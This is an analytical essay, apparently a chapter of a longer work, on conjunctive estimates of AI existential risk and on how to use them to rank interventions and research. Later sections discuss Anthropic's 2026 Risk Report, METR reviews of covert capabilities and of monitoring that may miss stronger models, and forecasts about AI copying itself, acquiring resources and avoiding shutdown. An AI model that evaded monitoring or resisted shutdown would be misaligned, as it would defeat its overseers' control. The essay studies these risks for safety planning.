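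Soares expects little of this. He calls Covid a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and says governments still hadn't stopped gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. AI has far more money behind it than that research does. He also thinks few systems will be capable enough to cause a disaster on that scale but too weak to kill everyone, so there may be no warning to learn from. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but it is evidence about the response to one kind of accident, so it doesn't justify setting s to zero.

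### What changed when people rebuilt the model

Rebuilding a model with a different structure tests how much the original structure matters. Froolow did this by adding time to Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI passes every step on the way to catastrophe, and Froolow estimates the probability that it does so before something else happens, such as a solution to alignment, a pandemic that kills everyone or a permanent totalitarian government. In each simulated run, the model draws the length of each stage from survey answers and records which outcome comes first.

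Froolow kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages, so only the structure changed. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median respondent expected such a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only these medians, the solution would always come slightly too late. But about 20% of the respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and the simulation includes those cases.

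A good part of the one-third fall in AI risk in this model comes from other catastrophes happening first, so humanity is less than a third safer overall. The model may also overstate the fall. A respondent who gave a 57% chance of disempowerment may already have allowed for somebody solving alignment in time, in which case the model counts that possibility twice. Froolow treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk entirely, and says that the new model is worse than Carlsmith's in several ways. Unlike Carlsmith's chain of premises, however, it can be used to estimate how the risk depends on when AI arrives. The modelled risk roughly halves if AI arrives in 2070 instead of 2024, because people have longer to find a solution.

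Shortening the chain of premises had less effect. In the earlier simulation that produced the 1.6% figure, Froolow merged premises that might not be separate, such as disempowerment and catastrophe, which left four draws in each run instead of six. Very low totals became less common, but the geometric mean of odds barely changed, because one low draw out of four is still enough to make the total small.

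Carlsmith's appendix also contains a three-premise version, which covers timelines, alignment difficulty and whether misaligned systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. It gives about 5%, the same as his six-premise version. The match shows that his numbers are consistent, but it is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't affect his estimate, because he had already worked out the longer version. Giving the short version to one group of new forecasters and the long version to another would be a better test.

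The argument in *AI Survival Stories* can also be stated as either two premises or four survival stories. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, gives the two premises as the claims that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise fails if one of two survival stories succeeds. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance of being true gets a 25% risk, but if she gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of success, she gets 6.25%. If she believes the risk is 25%, she should give each story only about a 29% chance of success.

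### What people miss when a list is incomplete

An experiment on car trouble suggests that people will assign too little probability to a line for "anything else", which an analyst might add to cover missing routes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some saw the full version, which had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a version with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

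If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for students and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shorter tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
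| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the sum of the shares that people who saw the full tree gave to "other" and to the branches missing from the shorter one. With the same branches missing, the students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" and the mechanics 41%. Even the mechanics gave "other" less than half of what it should have had. There were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, and the correct answers come from other people's judgements instead of repair records. Still, the shortfall is too large to be explained by rounding or small differences of opinion.

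In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. The way an analyst draws a tree can therefore change both the total probability and the ranking of the causes, even if everyone who sees it has the same knowledge.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low "other" estimates: ambiguity, credibility, and availability, meaning how easily the missing causes come to mind. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people don't think of the missing causes, a researcher should ask them to write their own list before showing them hers. If they trust her list too much, she could tell them it is incomplete.

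Carlsmith's equivalent of "other" is the percentage point or two he would add for scenarios outside his premises. He told Soares he could think of few such scenarios, mainly ones where somebody deploys a dangerous system by accident, where incentives are weaker than the premise requires, or where alignment is easy but people fail anyway. Soares also thought mainly of accidental deployment, along with odd cases that break a premise in an unexpected way. If Carlsmith underestimated this category by as much as the mechanics did, it would be worth two to four points. The mechanics' error shows that an expert's failure to think of other routes is weak evidence that there are none, though it can't be used to estimate the category's true size.

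An incomplete list can make a risk look too small or too large. If the list consists of ways to survive, leaving some out makes survival look less likely than it is.

### When the argument itself may be unsound

Even after all these checks, the argument may contain an error that nobody has found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. An analyst's calculation gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

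P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, so her estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

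Ord and colleagues think the chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. People make mistakes even in simple arithmetic that lives depend on. For example, hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

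*Probing the Improbable* uses the safety of particle colliders as its test case. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹², and the original figure would add almost nothing to it.

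Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. But when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate close to 100%. They add that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that every argument is flawed, though it can never rule this out.

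Thorstad's answers to the six premises show what this does to a sensitivity analysis. They multiply to about 0.00002%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the list of premises is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. These two figures are invented, and the second is especially hard to estimate. The total is

0.95 × 0.00002% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.05%

The second term is more than 2,000 times the first. Raising alignment difficulty from Thorstad's 0.1% to 1% would multiply the product of the premises by ten but leave the total at 0.05%. Raising it to Carlsmith's 40%, a 400-fold increase, would bring the total only to 0.058%. Doubling the chance that the list is wrong would double the total to 0.1%. The total's elasticity with respect to each premise falls from 1 to about 0.0004, so estimating the premises more precisely would barely make the total more precise.

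The same two figures barely affect Carlsmith's estimate, which falls from 5.1% to 4.9%. Ord and colleagues also expect the correction to matter little for moderate risks, and give the difference between 10% and 10.001% as an example. But an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet is more likely to be wrong than a calculation in physics. If the list has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, Carlsmith's estimate becomes 6.6%, with 3 percentage points coming from the possibility that the list is wrong. Halving his probability that alignment is difficult would then lower the total by about 27% instead of 50%.

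## Using the results to choose where to intervene

Halving the probability of any one of Carlsmith's six premises halves his estimate, so the multiplication gives no reason to prefer work on alignment to work on incentives or disempowerment. The choice depends on how much effort it takes to lower each probability.

### Comparing interventions by cost

An intervention that lowers one premise by an amount Δpᵢ, and leaves the others alone, reduces the total risk by

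Δpᵢ × P/pᵢ = P × (Δpᵢ/pᵢ)

The term in brackets is the proportional cut in the premise. The risk removed per unit of effort is therefore P times the proportional cut that a unit of effort buys. Here is how the rule works for three interventions with invented costs and effects:

| Intervention | Premise | Change | Proportional cut | Cost | Risk removed (points) | Points per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
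| Alignment research | Alignment difficulty | 40% to 34% | 15% | $300 million | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Promoting narrower AI tools | Incentives | 80% to 72% | 10% | $250 million | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Plans for shutting down dangerous systems | Disempowerment | 40% to 37% | 7.5% | $100 million | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Promoting narrower tools lowers the probability of its premise by the most percentage points but removes the least risk per dollar, because a drop of eight points from 80% cuts the risk by only a tenth. The shutdown plans remove the most risk per dollar but the least in total, so they aren't always the best purchase. A donor with $300 million who can't fund part of a project, or the same project twice, would remove twice as much risk by funding alignment research instead.

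P is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The superforecasters' credences multiply to about 0.2%. If they agreed with Carlsmith about the costs and the proportional cuts, they would rank the three interventions the same way but expect each to remove about a twenty-fifth as much risk as he would. They could therefore accept his ranking and still think that none of the interventions was worth funding.

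The same effort may reduce a likely premise by a smaller proportion than an unlikely one. Suppose a certain amount of effort halves the odds of any premise. It would lower alignment difficulty from 40% to 25%, a cut of more than a third, but incentives only from 80% to 67%, a cut of a sixth, and catastrophe from 95% to 90.5%, a cut of about a twentieth. Effort may not work this way, but a nearly certain premise is often hard to reduce because it has several causes. If dozens of companies each have their own reasons to build APS systems, persuading one of them to stop changes little.

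### When one intervention changes the value of another

Alignment research alone removes 0.77 points of risk, and the shutdown plans alone remove 0.39. Together they remove 1.10 points rather than the sum of 1.16, because whichever comes second acts on a risk that the other has already reduced. The effect is stronger when the cuts are larger. Halving the probability of one premise removes 50% of the original risk, halving a second removes a further 25%, and halving a third removes 12.5%.

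The opposite happens when survival needs several things to go right. Suppose humanity survives only if two conditions hold, each with a probability of 20%, so its chance of survival is 4%. Raising one probability to 40% brings this to 8%, and then raising the other to 40% brings it to 16%. The second improvement adds eight percentage points, twice as much as the first.

| Structure | At the start | After one project | After both |
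|---|---|---|---|
| Survival needs two conditions, 20% each | 4% chance of survival | 8% | 16% |
| Catastrophe needs two conditions, 40% each | 16% risk | 8% | 4% |

Suppose a pessimist holds the view in the first row and an optimist the view in the second, and each would fund a project only if it raised the chance of survival by at least five percentage points. The pessimist gains only four points from one project but 12 from two, which exceeds the ten she requires, so she should fund both or neither. The optimist gains eight points from the first project but only four from the second, so she should fund just one. Both want equally to avoid a catastrophe, and each choice is sensible given her beliefs.

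For the same reason, if the pessimist and the optimist learn that someone else has funded one of the projects, the pessimist will value the other project more and the optimist will value it less.

Whether the second project is worth more than the first depends more on the structure of the estimate than on optimism. If survival needs two conditions and each already has an 80% chance, making one certain adds 16 percentage points to the chance of survival, and then making the other certain adds 20. The second project is worth a quarter more than the first, whereas for the pessimist it is worth twice as much.

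### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply a conjunctive model to extinction risks of every kind. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience allows enough people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

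p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it finally gets past resilience.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest asking how many times interventions could halve each probability, rather than how many percentage points they could take off it. They expect a probability close to 100% to be especially hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid impact does global damage at once, so g is close to 1 and money spent on response is mostly wasted. That money would do more good if spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies for the years of darkness that an impact could cause.

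The same test leads to a different conclusion for an AI system that deliberately tries to kill everyone. Shelters and remote settlements might protect some people from a pandemic, but an intelligent enemy could anticipate survival plans and work around them. This makes e hard to lower, which is a reason to spend more on the first two layers.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending some of a large budget on each of the three layers if each has a reasonable chance of stopping the risk, because a layer becomes more expensive to improve once the cheapest improvements are done. Suppose the first halving of c costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion, while the first halving of g or e costs $3 billion. Someone with $3 billion should spend it all on prevention, which halves c twice and cuts the risk to a quarter. With $9 billion, she can halve c twice and g and e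 once each, which cuts the risk to a sixteenth, compared with an eighth if she spent only on prevention.

The advice to split a budget is weaker where returns don't diminish. A treaty might achieve little until the last major country signs it, and a partly developed vaccine protects nobody. Splitting a budget among three such projects could leave them all unfinished.

### Actions that affect several premises

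The interventions considered so far each lower only one probability, but some actions lower several. If better international cooperation cut c, g and e by a tenth each, extinction risk would fall by 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An analyst who counted only its effect on prevention would put the reduction at 10% and might wrongly rank cooperation below a project that cuts one of these probabilities by 15%.

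Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken humanity's defences without threatening extinction themselves, such as regional wars that make governments less willing to cooperate. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history. After a terrorist attack at one airport, airlines diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and taking off, and two of them collided on the runway. A risk assessment that listed only the causes of runway collisions would probably have left out an attack at a different airport.

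Other actions make one premise less likely and another more likely. Suppose governments let AI systems run the defences of their computer networks. This might make a hostile system easier to stop, lowering the probability of the disempowerment premise from 40% to 32%. But it would also give AI systems more access to critical machinery, and might raise the probability of the high-impact failures premise from 65% to 81%. The first change cuts the risk by a fifth and the second raises it by a quarter, so the total risk stays at 5.1%.

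Similar conflicts arise between different risks. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, found no place that is resilient against all of them. Isolation and self-sufficiency are among the factors that most often help. Australia does well against the widest range of scenarios, but even it would depend on continued trade and cooperation. The review concludes that many of the factors conflict, so a country has to decide which catastrophes to prioritize. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation, though they mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow the search for a treatment.

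### Changing a belief and changing the world

A premise's probability can fall because an analyst has learned something or because somebody has made the world safer, and both changes affect the product in the same way. The passenger in Katja Grace's boat example may find a map showing that the waterfall is small, which lowers her estimate of the danger without making the river any safer. Putting on a life jacket would reduce the danger itself.

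Carlsmith's catastrophe premise, that it would be terrible for humanity to lose power permanently, is partly an ethical claim. A philosopher who persuaded him to lower its probability from 95% to 50% would nearly halve his total, but humanity would be just as likely to lose power. Her argument would still affect his spending, because every intervention on the other five premises would be worth about half as much.

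The premise also has a factual part that people may be able to change. AI systems with somewhat decent values might leave humans a good life even after taking over, so developers could try to instil such values as a fallback. An analyst should separate doubt about ethics from doubt about what the AI systems would do before treating the premise as fixed or open to influence. The timelines premise has a similar division. Governments can change how much money and computing power developers have, although how hard it is in principle to build an APS system is fixed.

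One of Froolow's critics used urns to make a related point about simulated risks. Suppose somebody picks one of two urns at random and draws a ball from it, where a dangerous ball means catastrophe. Many pairs of urns give an overall risk of 10%, but the same action can reduce that risk by different amounts depending on the pair. In the table, the first kind of action halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from either urn, and the second halves the chance of picking the worse urn.

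| How the 10% risk arises | Risk after making both urns safer | Risk after making the worse urn less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of an urn with 10.1% risk, otherwise 9.9% | 5.3% | 9.95% |
| 50% chance of an urn with 19% risk, otherwise 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% chance of an urn with 99.1% risk, otherwise 0.1% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

In the last row, the outcome depends almost entirely on the choice of urn. Making the balls safer lowers the risk in the bad urn only from 99.1% to 98.2%, so nearly all the benefit has to come from avoiding that urn.

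Froolow's simulation produced many worlds with low risk and a few with high risk, but this implies that safety work seldom makes a difference only if nobody can influence which world we live in. Suppose a quarter of experts say alignment will almost certainly be easy and the rest say it will almost certainly fail. If they disagree about a fact of nature, research may be unnecessary if the first group is right and futile if the second is. But they may instead disagree about who will be able to build advanced AI. If only well-funded developers can, they can all afford alignment teams, whereas if anyone can, many won't bother. A policy that limited the technology to fewer developers could then move humanity from the dangerous world to the safe one. The survey answers are the same whichever disagreement the experts have, so they can't show whether acting is worthwhile.

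### When risk is low because AI systems are limited

A premise can also change without anyone trying to change it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses eight claims to argue that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

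Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

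It matters why a risk is low, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe covertly, a 20% chance that such a model is badly misaligned, and a 50% chance that safeguards then fail. The risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%, fifty times as high.

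Rising capability also changes the value of work on the other premises. Halving the chance that safeguards fail removes 0.05 percentage points of risk from the first model and 2.5 points from the second. If better safeguards take two years to develop, the P in the cost rule should be the risk expected in two years, not today's. A developer who waited until the risk was high to start would face that risk for two years without the better safeguards.

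The other two probabilities may also be worse than they look. Each should be estimated for a model that could covertly cause a catastrophe, but people base their impressions of alignment and monitoring mostly on models that couldn't. A monitor that reliably catches a weak model may miss a stronger one.

It is uncertain how long limited capabilities will keep the risk low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave far more access, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.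 These findings are indirect evidence about the first of Anthropic's eight claims, because skill at research differs from skill at concealment. Among the limitations of its argument, Anthropic lists that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

### Whether the estimates are reliable enough for policy

All these comparisons use probabilities that some researchers think governments should ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past cases, as car insurers do. She can derive the figure from a trustworthy model, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, using physics and thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. Or she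 can offer her own judgement and point to her track record.

They find none of these convincing for AI. There are no similar cases, and no established theory predicts whether people will lose control of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Judgements also vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that FRI ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

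A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimate is right, because ordinary forecasts barely test a person's judgement of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart with the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, would take around a hundred million predictions. The second forecaster might therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

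This is a strong objection to trusting very small probabilities, but a weaker one to trusting larger ones. In the calculation behind it, the number of predictions needed grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the lowest probability the forecaster will give. If she never went below 10%, about 10,000 predictions would be enough. That is still a lot, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI. But the tail problem alone doesn't explain why nobody could tell a 1% risk from a 30% risk.

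Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They don't examine why the estimates might be too low. They justify this by arguing that advocates are using high numbers to support limits on people's freedom, and so carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable way for a democracy to decide who must justify a policy, but estimating the size of the risk requires considering errors in both directions.

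They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also work well if the risk is high.

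Another reader objected that a policymaker can't tell from a probability of doom what a policy would change. If people would certainly deflect any asteroid on a collision course, the risk from asteroids is close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would bring the risk back. An analyst can calculate the asteroid risk without any human action and compare, but she can't do the same for AI, because people create the risk and companies make their products more controllable for ordinary commercial reasons. Probabilities can still inform AI policy, though the reader thought this probably made them useless, because a government can compare the risk under one policy with the risk under another and doesn't need a world without any safety work as its baseline. But Carlsmith's 5.1% is a single figure that already includes the precautions he expects people to take, so a government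 can't treat it as the risk of doing nothing.

### Checking whether a decision survives the range

An unreliable probability matters only if the decision depends on it. To find out, an analyst can calculate the decision threshold, the level of risk at which a policy is just worth its cost. Let V be what a government would pay to remove one percentage point of existential risk. The threshold, in percentage points, is

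(cost − other benefits) / (V × proportional cut in risk)

Suppose V is $1 trillion, and consider three invented policies.

| Policy | Cost | Other benefits | Proportional cut in risk | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI developers' computers | $10 billion | None | 1% | 1% |
| The same, if it also prevents ordinary cybercrime | $10 billion | $9 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
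| Broad restrictions on AI development | $5 trillion | None | 50% | 10% |

Carlsmith's low-end and high-end values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Securing the computers is worthwhile across almost all of that range even without the other benefits, so narrowing the range wouldn't change the decision. With those benefits, it is worthwhile even at the superforecasters' 0.2%. The restrictions are worthwhile at Kokotajlo's 43.5% but not at 5.1%, so the decision about them depends on the disputed probability.

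The thresholds depend just as much on V. If a government valued each point at $10 trillion, all three thresholds would be a tenth as high, and it would adopt the restrictions at any risk above 1%. People who disagree about a policy may therefore hold similar probabilities but disagree about what survival is worth or how well the policy would work.

For some risks, the decision to intervene doesn't depend on the chance of extinction. A government can fund vaccines, for example, without settling whether a pandemic could kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly wipe out humanity, but concludes that the likelihood of such events and the harm they would do strongly justify efforts to prevent them.

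Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for policies like these. But if a policy has to be helpful even when the existential risk is negligible, its other benefits must outweigh its costs, and the size of the risk doesn't affect the choice. Policymakers following that rule would reject the restrictions in the table however dangerous AI was. Rejecting them saves a net $4.5 trillion if the risk is 1%, but gives up a net gain of $15 trillion if it is 40%.

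When the best decision changes across the range of risk estimates, one option is to use the mean of the distribution. The net benefit of the restrictions rises linearly with the risk, so the average benefit depends only on the average risk, and the restrictions are worthwhile if that average is above 10%. A government may still prefer to leave the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which in this example means acting as though the average risk were below 10%.

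## Using the results to choose what to find out

A government that is unsure whether the risk is above its threshold can pay for research into one of the premises before it decides. The research is worth paying for only if some possible answer would change the decision. Sometimes no answer would, even when the premise causes most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

### The value of learning about one premise

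The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. For a single premise, the most that any research could be worth is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI(X) = E[max E(U | d, X)] − max E(U | d)

Here X is the premise, d is a possible decision, U measures how good the outcome is, and E means the average. "Max" means choosing the decision with the best average outcome. The first term is the best average outcome the government can get if it learns the answer before deciding, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best average outcome it can get by deciding now. The difference is never negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if the same decision is best whatever the answer.

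Suppose a government would pay $1 trillion for each percentage point of existential risk removed. A safeguard would cut the risk by a tenth and cost $350 billion, so it is worth buying only if the risk is above 3.5%. The government's analyst accepts Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% but thinks research could change two of the credences behind it. This example uses invented research results and assumes that the two premises vary independently.

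| Premise | Credence now | What research might show | Risk after each answer | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 30% (80% likely) or 80% (20% likely) | 3.9% or 10.3% | 76% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% (20% likely) or 45% (80% likely) | 2.6% or 5.8% | 19% |

Alignment difficulty causes most of the uncertainty, but learning about it is worth nothing here. The estimated risk stays above 3.5% after either answer, so the government would buy the safeguard anyway. Disempowerment causes much less uncertainty, but one of its answers would lower the estimated risk to 2.6%. The $350 billion safeguard would then bring only $257 billion of benefits, so not buying it would save $93 billion. That answer has a 20% chance, so the information is worth 0.20 × $93 billion, or about $19 billion.

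If the safeguard had a different price, the ranking could reverse:

| Cost of safeguard | Worth buying above | Choice without research | Value of learning about alignment difficulty | Value of learning about disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | Buy | 0 | 0 |
| $350 billion | 3.5% | Buy | 0 | $19 billion |
| $600 billion | 6% | Don't buy | $86 billion | 0 |
| $1.2 trillion | 12% | Don't buy | 0 | 0 |

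The premises and their uncertainty are the same in every row, so which premise is most worth studying depends on the decision the research is meant to inform.

The value of learning two things also isn't necessarily the sum of their separate values. With the $350 billion safeguard, learning about both premises is worth $25 billion, about $6.5 billion more than learning about disempowerment alone. If the government has decided against the safeguard because disempowerment turned out to be 20%, learning that alignment difficulty is 80% would bring the risk back to 5.1% and make the safeguard worth buying again.

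Real research is less reliable than perfect information. Suppose a study of disempowerment picks the correct value 80% of the time. If it reports the low value, that value is only 50% likely to be right, because the high one was four times as likely before the study. The risk is then 4.2%, so the government buys the safeguard anyway and the study has no value. The study would need to be right about 91% of the time to change the decision.

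### An attempt to find the questions that matter

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk was partly a search for informative questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating online and questioning one another in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

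The definition of catastrophe was narrower than Carlsmith's. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a world in which people survive under the permanent control of AI systems.

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 "cruxes", events that would change people's minds about the risk, usually with a deadline of 2030. The researchers turned the best suggestions into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's answers implied if the event didn't happen.

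They scored a question by how much its answer should improve a person's forecast of catastrophe:

score = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

C is the event, U is the catastrophe, and D(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much better a forecast of q does than a forecast of p on the logarithmic score if q is correct. A question scores high if its answer would change the forecast a lot and neither answer is close to certain. To make the scores easier to read, the researchers divided each by the score for learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

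For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks an event is 35% likely. She would put the risk at 28% if the event happens and 15.7% if it doesn't. The question of whether it will happen scores 2.1% of the maximum, which made it a strong question by the project's standards.

| Event by 2030 | Median score, worried group | Median score, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
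| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 0.29% | 0% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

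Each group's highest-scoring question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That helps little in choosing what to research, because it leaves open what evidence would persuade those people. Individuals often had a higher-scoring question of their own. The median participant's best question scored 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% in the sceptical group.

### How much of the gap the best question would close

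A separate score measured how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's estimates. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants they call Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a worried participant who put it at 22.9%. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

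The answer could widen or narrow the gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The researchers expected the gap to shrink on average because they gave the discovery a 22% chance, a compromise between Yael's 31.5% and Blake's 15%. With Yael's figure, the average gap stays at 22.7 points. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move their estimates in a particular direction, so even this small expected reduction comes from Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely the discovery is.

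The rest of the disagreement was mostly about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in deploying new systems. They also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that led them to kill everyone, thought killing everyone would be hard, and expected society to respond better to early dangers.

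The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. More general differences lay behind the forecasts. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

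These scores measure expected changes in belief, so a high score doesn't mean that the answer would help anyone make a decision. One sceptic thought the policy response to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should be the same as the response to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. A government that agreed would gain nothing by finding out which figure was right. A question with a low score can also matter to a decision. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from about 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two growing disasters in succession. The question of whether this will happen scored almost nothing because the sceptics thought it very unlikely, but it is one of the few events on the list that would take them past a threshold of 1%.

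### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk and that were at least 10% likely, in some cases given an earlier event. Linking these events gives a tree in which each branch has its own estimate of the final risk. For example, an expert might first estimate how likely AI is to take over some government functions by 2030, then how likely a dangerous attempt to gain power would be if it did and if it didn't.

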